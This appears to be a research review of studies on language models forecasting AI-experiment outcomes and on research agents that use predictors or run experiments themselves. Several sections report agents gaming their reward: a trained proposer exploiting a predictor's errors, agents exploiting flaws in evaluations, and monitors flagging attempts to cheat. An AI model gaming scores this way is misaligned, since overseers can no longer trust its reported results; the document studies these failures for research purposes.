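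Results from other tests are consistent with a small gain. GPT-5's accuracy on Mule and colleagues' pairs rose from 57.7% to 61.1% as its reasoning effort increased. On Ren and colleagues' harder test, in which only the dataset changes, Astra's accuracy rose from 44% to 52%, a difference of only four answers out of 50.

The type of question probably matters as well. A Kaggle idea comes with real code, a score and a description of the data, which a model can work through step by step. It might notice that a later stage undoes a change, or that a column reveals the answer. Ren and colleagues' questions offer little to work through beyond comparing the step sizes. The rest depends on how a particular architecture suits a particular dataset, and a model that doesn't know this can't work it out by reasoning more.

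Models don't always base their forecasts on the reasoning they write out. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 48%. One model that Mule and colleagues fine-tuned kept its accuracy but often justified its choice by saying that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates.

### Models and human researchers

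Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs from their own speciality. The researchers spent about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right for 29 (64.4%). The best researchers, one for each topic, got 27 right between them. Wen and colleagues picked these researchers after seeing the results, so 27 overstates how well the humans did, but the system's lead of two pairs out of 45 could easily be luck.

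Ten machine-learning researchers averaged 51% on Ren and colleagues' questions, and the best of them scored 66%. Each researcher answered only 50 questions, while the models answered all 500. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the best models' 76% and the human mean, but it could explain the gap between those models and the best researcher. The paper's abstract reports that the best researcher beat GPT-6 Astra on architecture by 65% to 38%, a comparison based on 22 questions. The difference probably reflects a real weakness in Astra. But Opus 5 scored 61% on architecture, so the result doesn't show that researchers in general understand architecture better than language models.

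The researchers did not work as they normally would in either comparison. They either judged ideas in a few minutes or worked on tiny artificial datasets, whereas a researcher's intuition comes from years of working with particular models. Bansal and colleagues did not test any humans.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a more realistic comparison in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 researchers, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for eight research tasks. A researcher or a language model described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent carried out every experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how many hours a model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

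Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, so it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as the human did in 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The human baseline is the best attempt from a small group, with at least two people attempting each task. The test also measures more than forecasting. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback, so a researcher who forecasts badly could still do well by learning quickly from each result.

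### From minutes to real training runs

The forecasts made without any results are about small experiments. Ren and colleagues trained their networks for at most 2,048 steps, and Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. The published ideas that Wen and colleagues used include larger projects, but the forecaster only has to choose between two finished methods.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of real training runs, including one planned to last 30.8 billion tokens. Each forecaster is given the settings, the code and the first 20% of the curve, and predicts the rest. A skill score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect. On ordinary loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, but a program that only extends the curve scored 0.62, so most of that skill needs no knowledge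 of AI research. The difference was larger on the noisy curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The best language model scored 0.43 on these, and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments comes closer to predicting an intervention. They trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the visible part of the run, so the early curve did not reflect it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly when given a description of the change. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right for 46% of the pairs. The pairs all come from one set of runs, so they are not 36 independent tests, but they show that the language models could predict something about the change's effect.

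The tests suggest that language models have a practical intuition for which changes usually help and which optimizers work in short runs, and the strongest can roughly estimate the size of the effect. Language models predict much less accurately when the result depends on how well an architecture suits a particular dataset, and an agent relying on their predictions would struggle most with unfamiliar combinations. Without any results to go on, they have shown skill at numerical forecasts only for runs lasting minutes, and none of these studies tested them on training a frontier model.

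## Experiments that give research agents a predictive model

Language models can forecast the results of some AI experiments from general knowledge, but moderately good forecasts may not change what an agent achieves. In 2026 several groups tested this by adding a predictor to a research agent and checking whether the agent chose better experiments, learned more or used less compute. In their tests on AI research, the predictor was always a language model that read code and text, with no video or sensor input and no body.

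### Past experiments in the prompt

Wang and colleagues, a group from Amazon and four universities, gave a language model the results of earlier experiments and asked it to predict new ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Run interventions such as a new optimizer or a different learning-rate schedule, and record the environment, the exact change and the measured gain each time.
2. Paste a few hundred of these records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5, along with a change whose result it has not seen.
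3. Ask for the median gain as a single number, without letting the model run code or search the web.

The model's parameters don't change, so it can learn from the records only by reading them. The full collection has 2,653 experiments from nine environments and took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about half a million dollars at three dollars per GPU-hour. Five environments train small, ordinary language models from scratch. One trains a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in stages instead of writing from left to right. Two train existing models further in mathematics or programming, and the last tunes how fast a finished model produces text.

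The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains in five environments, with records from the same environment. The last column is for nearest neighbours, a simple statistical method that finds the most similar recorded changes and predicts the median of their gains.

| Environment | Records supplied | Changes to predict | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5, with records | Nearest neighbours |
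|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Programming training | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Speed of text production | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Nearest neighbours did slightly better on average than Opus 5 without records, so a few hundred results from the right environment were about as useful as what a leading model has learned from reading about training. Opus 5 with records did better than either.

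Because a laboratory has no records from a project it is just starting, Wang and colleagues also tested transfer among the five small language models, using 244 records from four of them to predict 71 changes to the fifth. The records raised Opus 5's average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The correlation rose for all five models, but for two of them the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. Nearest neighbours reached only 0.36, well below the 0.63 that Opus 5 reached without records.

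### Muon on Nanochat

One failed prediction shows why similar changes are a poor guide in a new environment. Muon, an optimizer for a network's weight matrices, averages recent gradients, as many optimizers do, and then rescales the update so that it is about equally strong in every direction. The standard recipe in nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small chat model, already uses Muon.

Wang and colleagues tested a variant of Muon on Nanochat. Most of the similar changes in the other four environments had improved the score, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The score got worse by 0.036, about six times the standard deviation between random seeds. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would worsen by 0.035.

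In ĝ = M(E, a, H), the intervention a looked much the same everywhere, but the environment E differed. Adding Muon to a recipe without it can help, but changing a recipe that already has Muon replaces settings that somebody chose to work well together. Opus 5 could read in the description that Nanochat already used Muon. Ren and colleagues' models mostly failed to account for a new dataset, perhaps because the code shows which optimizer a recipe uses but not how a dataset will interact with an architecture.

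The near-perfect forecast is evidence of the model's general knowledge, not of the value of records. Across all 71 changes to Nanochat, however, records from elsewhere raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. A nearest-neighbour method scored −0.17 with the same records.

### Choosing three changes out of sixteen

The top of the ranking matters most for an agent. Wang and colleagues divided the test changes into random pools of 16, had each method pick three, and measured regret, defined as the gap between the best change in the pool and the best of the three picks. Records from the same environment cut regret by 58% on average. For the five small language models, records from the other environments cut it by 52%.

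These percentages don't show how good the choices already were. Averaged over the five small language models, three random picks fell short of the best change by 0.0111 bits per byte. Opus 5 fell short by 0.0025 without records and by 0.0012 with records from the other environments. Opus 5's general knowledge therefore removed 77% of the loss from choosing at random, and the records removed another 12%. If an automated researcher needs a research world model, a good language model already contains a useful one.

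Marin, another of the small language models, is the exception. Records from elsewhere slightly improved the overall ranking of changes to it, but regret rose from 0.00074 to 0.00079 bits per byte, and a second measure, which scores the order of the top three, also got worse. The rise in regret is tiny compared with the seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.0034. Opus 5 was already so close to the best choice on Marin that the records could barely improve on it.

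### Eight rounds of research

To test a series of research choices, Wang and colleagues also replayed a longer project on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and the predictor picked three from all those not yet tried. It then received the results and used them in later forecasts. The best gain after 24 picks was 15.8% higher when the predictor started with 244 records from the same environment, and 11.6% higher when the 244 records came from other environments.

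Both figures are averages over five replays that drew their changes from the same pool of 231, so the replays are not five independent projects. The agent also did not invent the changes. The test shows that better forecasts lead to better choices from a given list, but making such choices is only part of research.

The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to produce the records. A laboratory that had to run 244 experiments to obtain them could instead have tested all 128 changes in a replay with less compute. The benefit is therefore largest for laboratories that already have archives of past runs. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of failed experiments too.

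Forecasts cost little compared with a typical run. Predicting 16 changes with Opus 5 costs about $6.30, or 5% of one experiment at the median cost. But at three dollars per GPU-hour, one of Karpathy's five-minute runs costs 25 cents, while a forecast costs about 39 cents, so the agent would save money by running the experiment instead.

### Why these records help

Wang and colleagues repeated the OLMo3-100M test with 13 language models. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so every model did better with records than any did without them. Longer reasoning made much less difference. Moving Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. This comparison comes from one environment with 320 records. In the programming environment,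 which had 34 records, the improvement was half as large.

Wang and colleagues' records come from the same starting recipe, data and scoring as the change to be predicted, unlike the ten worked examples that made no clear difference in ArchitectureIQ. A record of a similar change is therefore direct evidence about the new one, and the full set of records shows how large gains usually are and which parts of the recipe matter.

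The number of records may also matter, but a shared environment is probably more important, since 34 records were enough to improve forecasts in the programming environment. The transfer results fit this explanation. When the records came from other environments, the rank correlation rose by 0.10 instead of 0.27, even though all five environments involved training small language models and scoring them on the same ten tasks.

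Forecasts improved with experimental results, as Liu expected. A language model learned from those results as plain text, without further training or a mature theory of why the changes worked, although Liu had doubted that language was enough.

### Predicted gains as a training signal

A predictor can also help train the model that proposes experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LM2LM, a reinforcement learning method that does this with three language models. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to a training recipe and is the only one of the three that is trained. GPT-6 Sol predicts the gains from these changes, with records of real experiments in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra writes the code when a change needs a real run.

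Reinforcement learning requires a reward for every proposal, and getting those rewards from real training runs would be expensive. Lin and colleagues consider 100 updates, each using 32 research situations with eight proposals per situation, for a total of 25,600 proposals. Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on a B200 GPU. Testing every proposal this way would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over 16 million dollars. Even at ten GPU-hours per run, the total would be 256,000 GPU-hours.

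LM2LM replaces most of those runs with predictions:

1. The proposer reads a task and a short log of earlier results, and writes eight proposals.
2. The predictor estimates the gain from each one.
3. The method divides each estimate by the typical size of gains on that task and caps extreme values.
4. It subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward. Training then makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

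The signal for proposal i is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R₈)/8, where Rᵢ is that proposal's reward. If the predictor overestimates all eight proposals by the same amount, the error cancels out. The reward also includes a small bonus for unusual ideas and penalties for repeated or unworkable ones, because a proposer could otherwise get high rewards by repeatedly suggesting one promising change.

### How the proposer exploits the predictor

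Errors that affect only some proposals do not cancel out. If the predictor overrates one kind of change, training makes the proposer suggest it more often, even though nobody has found that it works. Lin and colleagues observed this with a change to the number of tokens that Nanochat processes before each parameter update. The initial 100 records contained no example of this change. The predictor gave it rewards of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real reward was about −1.46. With the records left unchanged, its share of Nanochat proposals grew from about 30% to 79% within 64 training steps.

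The remedy is to run some of the proposals the predictor currently rates highest and add the results to its prompt. Lin and colleagues did this after steps 16, 40 and 64, for 100 additional runs in total. Seven proposals in the first batch used the Nanochat change, and five of them made the model worse. The predicted reward fell to −1.66, and by step 64 only 8% of the proposals for Nanochat used the change.

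Without this correction, the predictor eventually did worse than chance. Lin and colleagues measured how often it correctly ordered two proposals for the same situation. With fixed records, its accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, while random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy can fall below 50% because training fills the proposer's output with changes that the predictor overrates, so a high rating becomes evidence that a proposal is bad.

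With the regular real runs, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. To rule out other causes, Lin and colleagues scored the corrected system's proposals from step 128 twice. The predictor ordered 61% of pairs correctly with the updated records and 44% with the original ones. Even the corrected predictor misorders more than a third of pairs, but the proposer learns from thousands of comparisons, so a modest advantage over chance can add up.

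The choice of runs matters too. When Lin and colleagues picked the extra runs at random, the final proposer's average gain on ordinary language models was 0.0108 bits per byte instead of 0.0171. One randomly picked run tested replacing part of the attention mechanism in an OLMo-3 model, which happened to improve the score by 1.43%. The predictor then rated that change highly for other OLMo-3 models, but the change worsened their scores on average.

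### Gains against GPT-6 Sol

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer on models whose size or training budget it had not seen, in 60 research situations with ordinary language models and 18 with diffusion models. Each system made four proposals per situation, and the researchers tested all of them in real runs. The win rate is the share of situations in which the trained proposer's four proposals had the higher average gain.

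| Proposer | Average gain, ordinary models (bits per byte) | Average gain, diffusion models (nats per token) | Trained proposer's win rate, ordinary | Trained proposer's win rate, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −0.0079 | −0.042 | 93.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.0065 | 0.020 | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 0.0062 | 0.049 | 51.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 0.0171 | 0.071 | | |

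(A nat is a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms.)

On ordinary models, the trained proposer's average gain was almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol with records, yet it won only 31 of 60 situations. About four fifths of its average gain came from the 12 situations with Qwen3 models, of which it won 11, often by a wide margin. It also won 19 of 29 with OLMo-3, but lost all 17 with Nanochat. The Nanochat recipe left little to improve, and no system's best proposals gained more than 0.0012 on average there. Without Qwen3, the trained proposer's average gain was 0.0044, against at most 0.0031 for any other system.

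LM2LM can make a much smaller model competitive with GPT-6 Sol at proposing experiments, and far better on one model family, Qwen3. This advantage does not come from records of Qwen3 experiments. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues removed all Qwen3 models from training and from the predictor's prompt, and the proposer still gained 0.054 bits per byte on Qwen3 models, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol with records. However, the proposer had trained on OLMo-3 models, which use the same data and scoring.

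The proposer also learned to distinguish the environments. It came to include a Muon-style optimizer in 78% of its proposals for OLMo-3 and none of those for Nanochat. Real runs supported both decisions. The optimizer improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it, but when untrained Qwen3.8-27B proposed it for Nanochat, results worsened by 0.044 bits per byte on average.

Records were less reliable for generating ideas than for making forecasts. On ordinary models, GPT-6 Sol made worse proposals with 100, 150 or 200 records in its prompt than with none, and did as well as with none only when it had 300. As a predictor with just 100 records, it initially ordered 72% of pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues point out that LM2LM needed a third less data than the 300 records collected for GPT-6 Sol. That isn't a demanding comparison, because GPT-6 Sol did just as well on ordinary models with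 no records.

### Correcting a much weaker predictor

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, used predicted scores to train agents on Kaggle-style competitions. Their method, WMRL, also comes largely from Amazon. Its predictor is an untrained copy of the agent itself, a model with only 4 or 9 billion parameters. They write the predicted score as

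r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the real score, b is a systematic error (the bias) and ξ is random noise. They then prove, under standard assumptions, that the two errors hold back training in different ways. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of noise, but neither smaller steps nor longer training removes the effect of the bias. An agent that learns from biased predictions alone will therefore stop short of the best result.

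WMRL runs the solutions in about 10% of the groups. It uses the resulting scores to fit a curve that maps predicted scores to real ones, and gives real scores more weight when the predictions are noisy. The table shows the larger agent's average percentile on the original leaderboards of competitions it had not trained on.

| Training signal | Average percentile | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.6 | |
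| Real runs only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Predictions corrected by real runs | 21.6 | 349 |

Even uncorrected predictions from a small model produced most of the benefit of real runs. Mixing in real scores without the corrections helped little, giving 16.8. The theory implies that corrected training should only match training on real runs, so its 2.8-point lead may be partly luck, but the saving in compute is much clearer.

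### Predicting crashes

A predictor can speed up an agent without encoding much about which ideas work. In Yang, Liu and Liu's *DSWorld* (2026), the agent runs quick operations for real and sends slow ones, such as training a model, to a language model that predicts the outcome. This made reinforcement learning about 14 times faster, and the agent trained this way scored 17.7, compared with 18.1 for an agent trained on real runs and 13.8 for an untrained one. Replacing real runs with predictions also made searching for solutions three to six times faster, usually with similar scores.

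DSWorld's predictor was 95% accurate on whether a program would run and 92% accurate on the type of error. But it was close to chance at judging which idea was better, picking the higher-scoring of two working solutions only 51.8% of the time.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger predictor, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 497,056 logged programs from 17 Kaggle tasks. More than half of the programs had crashed or run out of time. The model predicts everything a program would print, including errors and the final score. On new programs for the same tasks, its prediction matched the real output 78% of the time, and its predicted score was within 5% of the real one equally often. Copying the score of the most similar old program came that close only 56% of the time, so the model had learned something about scores too.

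An agent that used these predictions to choose among four candidate programs reached an average leaderboard percentile of 52.1, compared with 45.4 for an agent without them. The agent without predictions produced a valid entry in 84% of its trials, compared with 98% for the agent with them, and a trial without a valid entry counts as zero. Dividing each average by the share of valid trials gives the average among valid entries, which is about 54 without predictions and 53 with them. The improvement could therefore come entirely from avoiding broken programs. This check is rough because the additional valid entries may have been on harder tasks, in which case the predictions also helped in other ways.

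Ko and colleagues saved a further 30% to 40% of the time spent on real runs by skipping a run when the predictor was confident. The agent still ran any program whose predicted score was the best so far, so a false forecast could not become its final entry. On three tasks outside the training data, the share of outputs the predictor got right fell from 78% to 53%. It still did better than a much larger model without this training, which got 42% right, but an agent on a new problem would have to run its programs more often.

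## Trials of agents that learn by running experiments

An agent can also work without a separate predictor by proposing many changes, running them all and keeping the ones that score well. This is the most practical form of the argument from digital work, because an agent that can measure every idea may not need to predict how any will turn out.

### Keeping whatever scores better

Karpathy left autoresearch running for two days on the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then made these changes to a model with twice as many layers. Its training time fell by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026).

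Only one run in 35 produced a useful change. That is a poor record for a forecaster, although Karpathy had already tuned the recipe carefully and may have left little to find. The low success rate matters little if runs are cheap. At 25 cents for a five-minute run, 700 runs cost 175 dollars, but they would cost nearly 89,000 dollars at the median of 127 dollars per run that Wang and colleagues computed.

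Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to change, while older AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison" in a post on X, but this was his opinion, not the result of a controlled test.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

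1. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. The system compiles the new program and scores it. Only correct programs with high scores go into the database.

AlphaEvolve also takes account of differences such as program length, so its database doesn't fill up with near-copies of one design. Each evaluation has a fixed time limit, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Researchers have used AlphaEvolve on data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) credits it with new algorithms that are provably correct.

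Algorithms suit this method unusually well. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that an evaluator can check a new way of multiplying matrices by trying it on random matrices and comparing the answers with those of the standard method. The program being tested is also the finished product, unlike a training recipe that works on a small model but is meant for a large one.

### Learning from executed ideas

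Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, applied the loop to training language models. A language model proposed ideas and turned them into code, and an automated system ran the code on many GPUs at once. One task was to improve a small model's mathematical ability with further training. The other was to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

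| | Starting recipe | Best recipe from search | Best human recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to the fixed loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Students on a Stanford course achieved the best human score in mathematics. The best training time came from a public leaderboard, and the agents' recipe took more than nine times as long.

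Each search had ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. At first, half of the new ideas in a round were variants of earlier successes and half had to be unlike anything already tried, but later rounds had more variants. Si and colleagues also had GPT-5 generate the same number of ideas without seeing any results. The two methods did about equally well in the first round, but the search did much better from the second round on, so its success didn't come from the number of ideas alone.

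An agent that runs every idea can find good ones it would miss if it ran only the kinds that look good on average. On the training-time task, the starting recipe had a loss of 3.255. GPT-5's changes to existing settings averaged 3.254, while its new algorithms averaged 3.894, which is far worse. Yet the best new algorithm reached 3.170, and the best change of settings only 3.195. A forecaster that predicted the typical result of each kind of idea would have steered the search away from the best one. But running every idea takes a lot of compute. Each run took 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so 800 ideas could use up to about 2,700 GPU-hours.

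Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas, with the results of real runs as the reward. The average idea improved on both tasks, but the best idea in each round did not. On the training-time task, the number of ideas that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 of the first 128 to 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. The two changes were swapping one normalization method for another and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training.

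A failed run earned a reward of zero, and ideas that came with longer reasoning failed more often, so the model could raise its average reward by repeating easy changes that always ran. The proposer in LM2LM also drifted towards one change, but that happened because its reward was a predicted gain and the prediction was wrong. Here the range of ideas shrank even though the reward was based on real measurements. Early attempts to reward variety showed no clear benefit.

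### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had to learn which of two chat answers was better from a much smaller model's labels, which were often wrong.

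The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods, while the researchers adjusted existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data helped guide their search.

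Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method carried over well to mathematics problems (0.94) and less well to code (0.47). Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's answers before training, which were much weaker for code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. That trial tested only one idea, in a simple form, but the researchers also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

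Anthropic suggests that many cheap trials might make up for a lack of research taste, the industry's term for experimental intuition. The study gives this some support. Several approaches worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail, and the agents did much worse when given a list of specific ideas that Claude had drawn up in advance than when they developed ideas as they went. Many ideas on the list sounded principled but didn't work.

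But the agents did more than try things and read scores. Wen and colleagues give the example of a run that fails because its gradients, the slopes that guide training, become enormous. A search based only on the final score might drop the whole approach, whereas an agent that reads the training log can change a setting and run it again. Choosing which setting to change requires some idea of the effect, so the agents were probably making predictions even though they had no separate predictor.

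### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the method to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Every method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

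The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five tests at once. For each test, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the new method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which favors methods that improve the scores on every test. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gets 30%, instead of the 50% that an ordinary average would give.

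Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues repeated the selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. This evidence of transfer is more convincing than that in the earlier study, although the larger models were still small by commercial standards.

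On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the best methods from a long search with typical human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The human proposals came from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, so in effect they relied on forecasting alone. On four of the behaviours, at least one human idea improved the model without damaging its other abilities, and the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours of searching to beat the best of these untested ideas.

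Before each run, an agent also read a survey of the literature and ranked a few candidate methods. In the sycophancy project, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it, though this compares only two runs. Starting from a researcher's idea brought no improvement in 30 runs.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 searched on the large model directly, so the result doesn't show that methods carry over from small models. The 65% was also measured with the same audit that guided the search.

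These results were possible because each run took only half an hour, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work. They propose training what amounts to a research world model to handle those failures, although their own agents have had some of the best results from running experiments.

### Two papers that their authors rejected

In each of these projects, people had chosen the score before the agents started. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a preset score. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how well they can be controlled. The other was how to detect that the data going into a model for tables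 has changed in character.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 for model usage, and GPU time for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors reviewed it.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was much better. The agents repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

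The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. When the team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at such work, and the team plans to test newer models.

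### Where the projects went wrong

The researchers supplied the question, so that choice wasn't to blame. The first ideas weren't to blame either, because both reviewers found them reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents failed most clearly at interpreting results. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the data project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

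Suppose, for example, that an approach has a one-in-three chance of working, and that in a small test a working approach passes only 30% of the time and a useless one passes 5% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that the approach works is still 27%, which is too high to justify giving up. If a working approach passed 90% of the time instead, a failure would reduce the chance to 5%, which would be a good reason to give up.

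Models can also draw different conclusions from the same finding. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave models Si and colleagues' results and asked what to study next. Because a high share of the ideas ran, Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that execution was no longer the problem and chose to change the training method. GPT-OSS 120B noticed that complex ideas failed more often and chose to improve the agent that writes the code, as the human author had done. Both choices are defensible, and the scores alone don't show which is better.

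The agents also chose their next steps badly. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and didn't allow the agents to report that they had no answer.

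The agents misjudged what a small experiment could show and how much they could do in the time left, and both are failures of prediction. But nobody asked them to predict the results of their experiments, so we can't tell from the study whether better forecasts would have helped. Neither project had an agreed measure of gain for a research world model to predict.

Wen and colleagues praised their agents for testing ideas with little compute before committing to full training, but the same habit did harm in Kirgis and colleagues' projects. One likely reason is that an agent with a reliable score can recover from dropping a good idea by mistake, since it or another agent may try the idea again in a later run and see from the score that it works. An agent writing a single paper may never discover that the idea it dropped was good.

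### A higher score is not always a better result

When an agent tries many changes, luck alone can improve its best score. Suppose 150 changes have no effect, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.0034 bits per byte, the lowest that Wang and colleagues measured. The best of the 150 would still be expected to look about 0.009 better than the starting recipe. Chen and colleagues note the same problem in their own comparison, where each winning method had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

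Repeating the winning run with new random seeds can show whether it won by luck, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the score, because the flaw affects every repeat. A test may contain a pattern that gives away the answers, or a change may alter how the result is measured. In Si and colleagues' early trials, for example, some changes gave the language model access to the text it was supposed to predict. This lowered the loss without making the model better at predicting, and the team had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent it.

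An agent can exploit flaws in a test without intending to deceive. A search that keeps whatever scores well will keep methods that exploit these flaws along with real improvements, and a longer search will find more of both. Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of the ways their agents raised the score without solving the problem. Some of these also worked on the separate test data because it contained the same patterns, so they recommend trying a method on entirely new datasets. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests and automated monitors, which flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. Most of these were repeated runs of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported result.

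Some research has no score that could be made trustworthy in this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that a body of automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. AI reviewers might eventually provide a substitute score. They rejected both drafts in Kirgis and colleagues' study, but both were poor, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

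### When trial can replace forecasting

Trial and error works best when runs are cheap compared with the value of what they find. If one run in 35 produces a useful change, each improvement costs about 9 dollars with Karpathy's five-minute runs and about 4,400 dollars at the median cost of an AI experiment. In their 2025 study of ideas that people carried out, Si and colleagues suggested training models to rank ideas before testing them, also because of cost.

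The score also has to measure what the researchers want. AlphaEvolve's score comes close to doing so when its evaluator can check an algorithm's answers directly. Validation loss is only an indirect measure of how useful a model will be.

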